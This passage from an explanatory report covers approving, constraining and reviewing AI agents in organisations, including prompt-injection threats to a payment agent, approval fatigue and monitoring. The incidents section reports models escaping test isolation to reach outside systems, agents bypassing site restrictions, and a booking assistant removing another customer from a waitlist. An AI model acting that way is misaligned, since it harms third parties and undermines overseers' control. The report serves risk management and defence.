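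Managers who want an agent approved have an incentive to exaggerate what competitors are doing. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups. They found that companies used fairly capable agents internally, for work that a person or a program could check, such as writing code. Agents that dealt with outsiders were tightly restricted, and mostly processed documents or answered customers' questions from approved material. Even most of the agent startups they knew of sold tightly restricted products. These consultations covered a small selection of organizations and were not a survey of the market. Still, a signer who hears that every competitor already has an autonomous agent should ask for names. Good security may also win business. *Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, 2018) describes it as a strategic choice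 that can give a company an advantage over its rivals.

Governments are also pushing for adoption, the US defense department most bluntly. The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy on January 9 in which Secretary Pete Hegseth told military leaders that "speed wins". He considers moving too slowly more dangerous for the military than "imperfect alignment", where an AI system's behavior doesn't fully match what its operators intend. One of the strategy's seven leading projects is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is to write a playbook for the "rapid and secure" deployment of agents in office work.

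Hegseth also called for officials to eliminate blockers in areas such as authorizations to operate, testing and certification, and to approach risk tradeoffs as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department also wants to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Authorizing officials keep their role but will have much less time to carry it out. If a red team needed three weeks to test an agent, at most nine days would remain to fix what it found.

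The pressure has continued since. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department has historically deployed too little AI. In July, the Department of the Navy announced its own plan, effective immediately, for a force that uses AI to make decisions faster (*Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data*, 2026).

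This argument is serious because a company that waits a year loses some profit, while a military that waits may face an enemy that didn't, and soldiers could die. The harm from delay could be far greater than anything in the payment example. But Hegseth makes the comparison once for the whole department, and the balance must differ between a tool that drafts supply orders and one that helps select targets. The strategy doesn't estimate either risk or set a level at which a system would be too risky. It requires monthly reports on how fast the leading projects are deploying, and measures of usage and mission impact, but no count of incidents or accepted risks. Officials will therefore pay more attention to speed and usage than to incidents and risks.

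Less than four months later, the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, co-wrote the six-agency guidance that advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. An official deciding whether to approve a military agent can find support for nearly any decision in one document or the other. The sensible course is to estimate, in writing, the losses from delaying that particular system as carefully as the losses from an attack.

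### Narrowing an agent until someone will approve it

In many organizations, the person who assesses the risk can't find a way to approve an agent. An ordinary assessment starts with a list of everything the system will do. Reid and colleagues explain that nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent, whose behavior also varies from one run to the next. Assessors won't authorize a system they can't characterize, so many broad agents never get past the experimental stage. Organizations usually respond by restricting an agent's possible actions until it fits a traditional assessment. Reid and colleagues don't say how many agents assessors have turned down, but they did find restricted agents in use, which is consistent with their account.

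They see both benefits and drawbacks in this. A narrow agent can still be valuable if it makes a simple decision many times, but organizations lose the uses that need flexibility. Whether that loss matters depends on the task. The payment company gave up a sixth of its agent's value to remove nearly all of the risk, which was a good trade. A research assistant that may consult only five approved websites might not be worth having. Tripathi and colleagues tested one set of software limits on company agents. The limits intervened in 94.8% of events that broke the rules, and the agents still finished 86.9% of their tasks. Because the researchers wrote both the rules and the measures of success, these figures are only weak evidence that agents can remain useful under strict limits.

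Narrowing can also satisfy the assessor without reducing the risk. A team might split a broad agent into one that reads messages, one that updates supplier records and one that prepares payments, and submit each for separate approval. Each looks harmless alone, but if they pass work to one another, an attacker's message can travel from the first to the last, and the company has in effect deployed the original agent. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, and recommend testing the whole system. An assessor should therefore ask where an agent's output goes, and assess connected agents as one.

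Reid and colleagues suggest two other approaches for agents that have to stay broad. An organization could approve each plan the agent proposes, rather than the agent in general. This would work for a few large tasks a week, but with hundreds a day the approvers would tire just as payment reviewers do. Or it could treat the agent like an apprentice and give it more responsibility as it builds a record of good work. They point out that an AI system, unlike an apprentice, can't answer for its mistakes, so a person would still have to. As in a trial run, good ordinary work would also reveal little about how the agent would respond to an attack.

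*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed by Singapore's government technology agency. Assessors list an agent's capabilities, such as "internet and search access" and "business transactions", instead of everything it might do. This avoids part of the difficulty, because the list of capabilities is short, while nobody can list everything an agent might do with a web browser and a payment account. Each capability has known risks, and each risk has recommended controls, some of them compulsory. Every agent also has risks that come from its model, tools and overall design.

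The organization then scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum score for each. Khoo and colleagues apply this to two invented agents. A research assistant that searches the web and writes reports has 38 possible risks. With minimum scores of three for impact and four for likelihood, ten remain, and the team has to adopt or adapt 17 controls. A coding agent that builds web applications for people who can't program has 48 possible risks, of which 25 remain under a slightly stricter policy. A development team can see from the start that an extra capability will mean extra work, so it has a reason to leave out those it doesn't need. This narrows the agent during design, when doing so takes little work, and the assessor doesn't have to refuse anything.

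The method is less helpful with risks that can arise when two or more capabilities interact. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge these risks but leave them to a final check of the residual risk, which depends on the reviewer's judgment. The research assistant's three capabilities form three pairs to consider, while the coding agent's seven form 21, not counting groups of three or more.

The minimum scores could also remove the wrong risks. In the research assistant's case, a risk has to reach both minimums to count, so a catastrophe with an impact of five and a likelihood of three would need no specific controls. This step would probably also remove the payment agent's one in 500 chance of a $50 million loss. An organization that adopts the framework can fix this by keeping any risk with the highest impact score on the list, however unlikely it seems.

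## Writing the acceptance with limits, conditions and an end date

A signer who has chosen the narrowed payment agent has to write the decision down. People will reread the document when the vendor replaces the model, when a manager wants a higher payment limit, or after a fraud, and by then the signer may have left. The document has to be precise enough for someone who wasn't involved in the decision to tell whether the agent now running is the one the signer approved.

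### What the record contains

US agencies already have a basic template. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, an authorization includes the decision, its terms and conditions, an end date or renewal schedule, and any events that should trigger a review. The authorizing official must keep checking that staff follow the conditions and can rescind the authorization if they don't, for example if they stop monitoring the system.

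The acceptance record for an agent should give the exact version of the model and any fallback model, along with the agent's tools and settings, because a change to any of these may change the agent's behavior. It should also list the permitted tasks and data, and the uses staff are most likely to try next, because a description such as "prepares payments" does not make clear whether the agent may answer a supplier who disputes an invoice.

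The acceptance should describe the residual risk in plain words, such as "a criminal who emails the agent could make it pay a false invoice, at a cost of up to $20,000". Readers are less likely to disagree about that than about "medium", which two people can take to mean losses that differ by a factor of a hundred. The evidence needs dates and version numbers so that a later reader can see which tests no longer apply. If an adviser objected, the record should include the objection and the signer's answer. This gives advisers more reason to speak up and shows the next reviewer where to look first.

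Organizations are most tempted to leave out the end date. NIST lets an agency that uses a shared or cloud service issue a simpler "authorization to use", which needs no end date as long as the agency still accepts the risk and the provider's own authorization remains valid. The agency has to make sure that the provider reports significant changes. This is weak protection for a company deploying an AI agent, because one missed email could leave it running a model that nobody assessed. With a fixed end date, the company would catch the mistake at renewal. Renewal should require new evidence as well as a new signature, or it can become a formality, as it could for the M-25-21 waivers that officials recertify each year.

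### Conditions that still work when an attacker controls the model

Nobody can yet fix prompt injection, so most conditions in the record are compensating controls, which are safeguards used in place of a fix. The useful ones limit the damage even if the model does exactly what an attacker wants. Each also has drawbacks, which the signer should know about because staff tend to work around conditions that get in their way.

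Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs. The payment agent needs to read invoices and pay suppliers on file, but not to edit bank details. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend giving agents credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. These limits take engineering time and make the agent less useful, a loss of $100,000 a year in the earlier calculation.

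A separate identity gives the agent its own account and keys, so investigators can tell its actions from an employee's and staff can cut it off without locking anyone else out. A separate identity does not prevent attacks, since a hijacked agent still has a valid account. Someone also has to issue, renew and withdraw the keys, which takes substantial work once a company has dozens of agents.

Isolation keeps the agent in a closed environment, so that an attacker who controls it can't move on to other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approach "safe but high-maintenance" because engineers have to configure each new capability. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test in which models found an unknown flaw in third-party software inside the test environment and reached the internet. They then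 got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to obtain the answer to their task. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the usual safeguards, and an invoice agent is much less likely to try this. Still, a flaw in the surrounding software was enough to break the isolation, so the signer shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

Spending limits cap the loss directly. They need to cover the total as well as each payment, since an attacker can split a large theft into small payments. They should also cover the agent's own running costs. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a scenario from the insurer Cowbell in which a quoting agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps launching more agents, and the charges mount until the business suspends it. Limits also block legitimate payments when a busy month exceeds them, so some honest suppliers will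 wait for their money.

Logs don't prevent incidents by themselves, but they help investigators work out what happened and shorten an incident if someone reads them. The agent must not be able to edit them. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agent logs grow large and repetitive, which makes them expensive to store and hard to search. They also accumulate confidential material that the company then has to protect. For the payment agent, a short daily list of payments that someone reads is probably more useful than a complete archive left unread.

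Finally, staff need a way to stop the agent that works even if it doesn't follow instructions. Typing "stop" into a chat window isn't enough if the agent has started other agents or scheduled payments for the night. Revoking its access keys is more reliable, provided someone has tested this and checked what happens to payments already on their way. The test interrupts work, and the company has to keep enough people who can process invoices by hand, which gets harder as the staff who used to do the job leave or forget how.

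Sometimes a system can't enforce a condition of the acceptance. An old payment program may have no setting for a maximum payment, but the bank may be able to put a limit on the account. The record should name both the missing control and its substitute, because otherwise whoever later switches banks won't know that the limit mattered.

### Widening the agent's authority in phases

After the OpenAI test, the Australian Signals Directorate repeated the six agencies' advice to deploy agents in phases, adding that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. An acceptance should therefore cover only the current phase. For example, the company needs a new acceptance before the payment agent moves from drafting payments to making small ones on its own, and it should decide in advance what evidence that acceptance will require.

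That evidence should include how the agent held up under attack as well as how long it ran without trouble. Each month that the narrowed agent only drafts payments could lose up to about $42,000 of its $500,000 in yearly savings, so managers will push to shorten the phases. The six agencies also want controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier work on its own, so only a person should be able to raise the agent's limit.

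The same reasoning applies to approvals. According to ASD's ACSC and its partners, the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. An agent that an attacker controls would treat a fraudulent payment as routine. Fixed rules in the payment software avoid this problem, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment to a new supplier.

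The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that high-stakes actions require a person's approval as well. Approval by several agents helps less when they share a model and its flaws.

### Whether human approval works

Executives ask for human approval more readily than any other condition, but the evidence that it works is poor when requests are frequent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Anthropic's coding agent normally asked users before it ran commands, and users approved 97% of the requests. To test whether users read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and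 about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have added almost nothing. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%. This probably understates what people can do, because someone who sees only a few requests should read them more carefully. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

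The earlier calculation for the unrestricted payment agent assumed that approval stops 75% of successful attacks. If the company's reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, and the attack success rate was 10%, approval would prevent about $109,000 of the $800,000 expected loss and cost $100,000. If they caught only 5% of the fraudulent payments, it would prevent $40,000, which is less than it costs. Payment clerks may do much better, because they can compare an invoice with an order and checking is their job. The company could test this by planting errors, as Reid and colleagues recommend.

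*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in real projects. People reviewing code written by AI agents approved more over time while writing 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits habit better than justified trust. However, the study can't fully rule out that reviewers had correctly learned the code was good.

People also approve things they can't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A payment reviewer who sees only "Approve payment 48213?" is in the same position. The screen should show the supplier, the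 amount, the matching order and anything unusual.

The number of requests matters as much as their wording. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a system that sends five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. A reviewer can read all five carefully, but by the three-hundredth routine request is likely to be clicking automatically. The payment agent's 80 payments a day leave one full-time reviewer six minutes for each. At 500 a day, the reviewer would have less than a minute for each, and the company would have to slow the agent down, hire more reviewers or admit that nobody is checking the payments.

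According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for review, and Perplexity and Anthropic called approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers out or giving them harmless-looking summaries.

Human approval can still be a good condition for a few decisions that are hard to reverse. A person might approve new suppliers and changed bank details, perhaps five times a day, after phoning the supplier on a number already on file. People also seem to engage more with larger questions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed but only 3% of single requests, although they may have rejected some plans for being unhelpful rather than dangerous. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*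 (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing people who don't benefit from the approval, which would rule out a purchasing manager whose bonus depends on faster payments.

### What the developer's contract leaves with the customer

The standard terms give a company little reason to expect the AI developer to pay if an agent causes a loss. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make the customer responsible for the actions that agents take on its behalf, for supervising them in a way that suits the task, and for the transactions they make. OpenAI provides beta features "as-is", without promising to cover claims against the customer, so a signer should check whether the agent depends on any beta features.

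OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025, since replaced by a January 2026 version, shows how such contracts limit compensation. It excluded most indirect losses, such as lost profits, and capped each side's total liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. The cap didn't apply to gross negligence, willful misconduct or OpenAI's promise to cover certain intellectual property claims. If OpenAI breached its security commitments, it could be liable for indirect losses, but only up to the cap. If the payment company spent $50,000 a year on the service and lost $400,000 in one attack, it could ordinarily recover at most $50,000, and only after showing that OpenAI was liable. That would be difficult to show if the attack was a prompt injection that worked because language models are vulnerable to it.

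The agreement also required OpenAI to give notice of updates that materially reduced the service's functionality. An update that made the model easier to hijack might not count, so a buyer should ask for notice of every model change.

Consumer accounts offer even less recourse. Loyal Agents, a project that proposes duties of loyalty for AI agents, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that all four made users bear the risk of their own actions. Google's general terms capped its liability at the greater of $200 or twelve months of fees. If an employee connects a personal account to company systems, the company may be left with a claim worth only a few hundred dollars.

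Loyal Agents points out that a company that builds agents on top of these models can promise its customers more. A large buyer can ask such a vendor for a liability cap that matches the realistic loss, access to logs, and help during an incident. But if a startup with $1 million in the bank promises to pay $5 million, that promise is worth at most $1 million unless the startup has insurance.

### Insurance for agents in 2025 and 2026

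For years, ordinary business insurance policies might have covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Insurers have begun to exclude those losses. In 2025, Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion extends to a company's policies and procedures on AI. Directors whose policy has this exclusion could be uninsured if shareholders sued them for approving an agent.

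In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, added three optional exclusions for generative AI to general liability insurance. They remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, or harms such as defamation, depending on the form. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the independent insurance agents' association (the Big "I"), quotes a definition of generative AI broad enough to include the language model in almost any agent. The exclusions matter most for agents that could injure someone or damage property. They make little difference to the payment company, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a company's own stolen money.

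Several large insurers, including AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, have asked regulators for permission to limit their AI liability, according to S&P Global. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* also names Liberty Mutual, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and CNA among the top filers early in the year. An insurer can file an exclusion without using it. The head of Testudo, a startup that sells AI liability cover and benefits if insurers adopt the ISO exclusions, predicted that 95% of them would do so immediately. In July, one of the people who drafted the exclusions still didn't know how many insurers had adopted them.

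Cyber policies have kept more of their AI coverage. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber insurers are clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. QBE, for example, still covers an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident. Coverage is less certain when there is no attacker. If the payment agent misreads a record and pays 300 invoices twice, a cyber insurer may refuse to pay because nobody has broken in. *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, by the law firm Fenwick, uses the term "gap risk" for this problem, in which insurers narrow each policy separately and a loss can end up covered by none of them.

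Some insurers now sell cover for that gap. Munich Re, Armilla and AXA XL cover particular AI failures, such as a model that performs worse than promised. Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized US businesses, available from January 1, 2027, is designed for AI agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it may cover money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls, as well as runaway usage charges and claims by third parties. One of Cowbell's examples is an accounts payable agent that makes duplicate payments to a supplier that later goes into liquidation.

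The policy pays after an "AI incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorized scope or acting without required approval. A company that never wrote down the scope or the approvals would have trouble proving that either happened. Cowbell also considers how well a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls apply, according to Bacudo. A company therefore has to make most of the same decisions whether or not it wants insurance.

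Insurance payouts are capped and can't undo every harm. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies at once, which is when a company might need the cover most. NIST makes the agency that uses a provider's system accountable for the risk to itself and to others, regardless of what risk the provider has accepted. A sensible rule for a private signer is to decide whether the risk would be tolerable if the insurer refused to pay.

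### A completed record and a vague one

The record below is for the narrowed payment agent and uses the invented figures from the earlier calculation. The company limits the total paid to each supplier per week and checks payments every Friday, to keep the loss from a successful attack to about $20,000.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Payment agent, release 2.3, with settings of October 26, 2026. Main model version 5.2, fallback model version 4.8. |
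| Permitted work | Read the supplier mailbox, match invoices to orders, and pay suppliers whose bank details are on file. |
| Forbidden work | Add suppliers, change bank details, settle disputes, or open payroll and contract files. |
| Residual risk | Hidden instructions in a message could make the agent pay a false invoice. We expect 20 attacks a year, of which 1% to 10% succeed, at up to $20,000 each. The average yearly loss is $4,000 to $40,000, or up to $400,000 if attacks are ten times as common. A criminal who controls several approved suppliers could take more. Suppliers could also receive money late. |
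| Reason to proceed | Saves $500,000 a year. After $150,000 for a possible rebuild and the expected losses, the first-year gain over waiting is $310,000 to $346,000. |
| Evidence | Outside specialists made 300 attempts on this version from November 2 to 20. Nine succeeded, and none got past the payment limits. In a four-week trial, staff made every payment themselves. |
| Conditions | Payment software rejects anything over $5,000, or over $20,000 a week to one supplier. The agent has its own account and can't reach other finance systems or edit logs. Staff approve new suppliers and bank details by phone, and compare all payments with orders every Friday. The duty manager can cut off the agent's keys within five minutes, and practices monthly. |
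| Dissent | The head of information security wanted a person to approve every payment for a year. Declined: this would cost $100,000 and prevent at most about $30,000 of expected losses at the current number of attacks. |
| Insurance | The insurer hasn't confirmed cover. The figures assume that it pays nothing. |
| Signer | Ruth Adler, chief financial officer, with authority over purchasing and payments. December 1, 2026. |
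| End date | June 1, 2027. |
| Events that end it sooner | A new model, tool or permission; a higher limit; a missed Friday check; a successful attack; more than ten detected attacks in a month. |

Someone who disagrees with this decision could identify the exact part they dispute. For example, the limit is ten attacks a month because, at a 10% success rate, about 175 attacks a year would cancel the gain from deploying now instead of waiting. An auditor who thinks the company detects only half of the attacks could argue for a limit of five.

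Many companies would write something closer to this: "The AI Steering Committee has reviewed the payments assistant and considers the residual risk low. Appropriate safeguards and human oversight are in place. The committee will keep the risk under review."

Suppose the vendor replaces the model in February. Nobody can tell whether the approval still applies, so the agent keeps running. In March, a manager who is tired of processing large invoices by hand raises the payment limit to $50,000, which the note doesn't forbid. In April, a criminal steals $45,000. The purchasing department thought "human oversight" meant the Friday check, while the finance department thought someone was approving each payment. "Low" risk could have meant losing $4,000 a year or $400,000. None of the committee's 11 members signed the note, and the head of information security can't prove having objected.

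## Reviewing the acceptance after deployment

The acceptance for the payment agent runs until June 1, 2027, but it could be out of date long before then. It describes one version of a model with a particular set of tools, tested against the attacks that specialists knew in November 2026. A payroll program mostly stays the same until someone at the company installs a new version, but an agent can change when its vendor replaces the model, and its risk can change when criminals find a better attack.

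### Four ways an acceptance goes out of date

The most obvious change is a new model. Buyers expect an update to be safer, and it often does resist prompt injection better, but a more capable model may also get past a safeguard that stopped its predecessor. OpenAI describes a long-running model that spent an hour finding a flaw in its closed-off environment so that it could publish its work on an outside site. The safeguard had seemed adequate because earlier models had failed to find a way out and given up on that part of the task. A company that changes models therefore needs to retest the software around the model as well as the model itself.

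A full retest takes a long time. The specialists who tested the payment agent needed almost three weeks to make 300 attempts, of which nine (3%) succeeded. A quick test of 60 new attacks would usually detect a large rise in the success rate. Six or more attacks would succeed in only about 1% of such tests if the true rate were still 3%, but in about 90% if it had risen to 15%. The company could agree in advance to stop the agent if six or more attacks succeed, and otherwise to let it run for another month while the specialists do the full test.

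Staff also add tools and permissions, usually one at a time and for good reasons. A manager may connect the agent to a shared calendar to show it which approvers are on holiday, but strangers can then reach the agent through meeting invitations. Software can compare the live configuration with the approved inventory every night, which is more reliable than expecting people to report each change. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must similarly revise its own safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, and it reconsiders the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

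Other departments or systems may come to rely on the agent without its risk owner knowing. For example, the treasury department might start using the agent's list of upcoming payments to decide how much cash to keep available. An error that would once have delayed an invoice could now leave the company without enough cash for payroll, so the residual risk has grown even though the agent hasn't changed. The dependence also makes the agent harder to switch off. Anyone who wants to use the agent's output should have to ask the risk owner first, and the risk owner can check the access logs for anyone who didn't.

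Attackers improve their methods over time, as Claude Opus 5's worse results against newer attacks suggest. A company may get no warning, since a successful attacker has good reason to avoid detection. That is the best argument for reviewing a risk acceptance on a fixed date even if nothing seems to have happened.

| What changed | How the company finds out | What to do before continuing |
|---|---|---|
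| Main or fallback model | Contractual notice, and a nightly check of the version in use | Quick attack test and a new test of the isolation, then a full test within a month |
| Tool, permission or limit | Nightly comparison with the approved inventory | Remove the addition until the signer has considered the new combination |
| Another system uses the output | Requests to the risk owner, checked against access logs | Rewrite the residual risk, with the other system's owner also signing |
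| Attackers' methods | Vendor warnings, published attacks, a rise in detected attempts | Try the new attacks on the agent as configured |
| Nothing that anyone noticed | The end date | New attack tests, and a review of incidents and exceptions |

### Fixed terms and continuous authorization

For many years, US agencies had to reauthorize each system at least every three years. NIST now also lets them use ongoing authorization, in which the authorizing official follows the results of continuous monitoring and reconsiders the risk at agreed intervals instead of waiting for an expiry date. Staff no longer have to rebuild a large package of documents that was accurate for only a few weeks.

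Continuous authorization seems well suited to agents because they change often, but it only works if the monitoring detects the changes that matter. Suppose an agent goes through ten relevant changes a year and staff overlook one in five. The chance that they have overlooked at least one is 67% after six months and over 99% after three years. An end date limits how long these mistakes last, though it doesn't prevent them.

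A company can combine continuous authorization with fixed-term acceptance by continuously monitoring whatever software can check, such as versions, permissions and spending, and keeping a fixed end date for everything else. Six months is reasonable for the payment agent. A company that can't list its agents or reconstruct what one of them did last month isn't ready for continuous authorization and should use shorter terms.

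### Incidents that tested an acceptance

The best-documented incidents of 2026 come mainly from AI developers, which often test models with the usual safeguards off and publish more about their failures than their customers do. These incidents are poor evidence of how often an invoice agent will misbehave, but they are more useful for showing which assumptions fail and how long the failures go unnoticed.

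Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included the fourth case. That case dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

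Anthropic also added an automated check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An ordinary company can run a simpler check. If it accepted the risk on the basis that an agent has no internet access, a small program can try to reach an outside address from the agent's environment every day and raise an alarm if it succeeds.

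In another test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model's cyber safeguards were off, and AISI was relying on it to stay within the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

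Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes incidents closer to office work than either of these cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The detailed examples came from tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the report (2026). In most of them, Claude couldn't finish the task as set and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Any company that gives an agent a tedious job on the open web could have the same problem.

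Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). PyTorchKR adds that access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. The company thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. But it points out that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it doesn't rely on better instructions alone. The suspension covers evaluations, although some of the actions happened during internal use, where cutting off web access would be more disruptive.

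In an OpenAI incident on September 20, monitoring detected the problem quickly, but the response was slow. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

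OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. When it restarted, it barred internet access for frontier training and began a campaign to find weaknesses in its own research systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system the company has built, which tracks the models running across its research infrastructure and stops their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the halt system goes down, the models stop too. This is a sensible design, although a fault in the halt system will interrupt legitimate work. The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to intervene, so the company still needs people willing to decide quickly.

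Outside organizations learned of some incidents much later. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities didn't learn of it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. An acceptance should specify who will inform outsiders and how quickly, because the people affected may have no other way to find out.

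In a smaller Australian case in August, an ordinary customer asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It couldn't undo the removal. The gym's limit evidently depended on customers using the system as intended. GovTech Review doesn't report how long it took anyone to notice or whether the gym changed its software. In response, Australia's cyber agency repeated its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person approve their actions, especially where other people or outside services are involved.

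The user would probably have called this task low-risk, and it was low-risk for the user, but the customer on the waiting list bore the loss. A company that approves an agent should ask what the agent could do to other people's systems as well as the company's own. It should also review its acceptance of the risk after any outside complaint, even a minor one.

### How often agents exceed their scope

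A survey published in late summer suggests that such behavior is common, as 65% of enterprises had seen an agent act outside its intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells security products and benefits if buyers are worried. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 72%.

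Mascellino doesn't give the wording of the question, and this matters more than the sampling error because "outside its intended scope" could mean opening one unnecessary folder or deleting a customer database. About 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact on the organization, and 35.6% had caught a near miss before any material harm. Near misses account for more than half of this combined 65%, so most of the affected enterprises had probably suffered no serious damage.

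The figure also counts enterprises, not agents. If every enterprise had 30 agents, and each agent had a 3.4% chance of exceeding its scope, about 65% of enterprises would have at least one incident. The survey is therefore compatible with agents that nearly always stay within scope, but it suggests that a company with dozens of agents should expect an incident and plan for it.

The answers about response are more worrying. Only 32.2% said they could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Just over 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the previous 30 days, and 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents. People tend to overstate how well their own departments work, so the true figures may be worse. A signer at one of these companies can't assume that somebody would have reported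 a problem.

### Normalization of deviance

People can also stop seeing the problems that do get reported. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 although engineers had warned about the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Hot gas burned through a joint, and all seven crew members died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that most of the people involved had followed the procedures, and she rejected a popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

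Under the original design, hot gas was never supposed to damage the seals. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they analyzed it, concluded there was still a margin of safety, and kept flying. Later shuttles came back with worse damage, and each time the engineers found reasons to treat it as acceptable. In 1985, NASA made the seals a formal constraint on launching, then waived the constraint for each flight that followed. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People depart from a rule, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the standard by which they judge the next one.

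The safe landings reassured people more than they should have. Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. By the same arithmetic as for red-team tests, 24 successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of almost 12%. The damaged seals were better evidence of the risk, but people had grown used to them.

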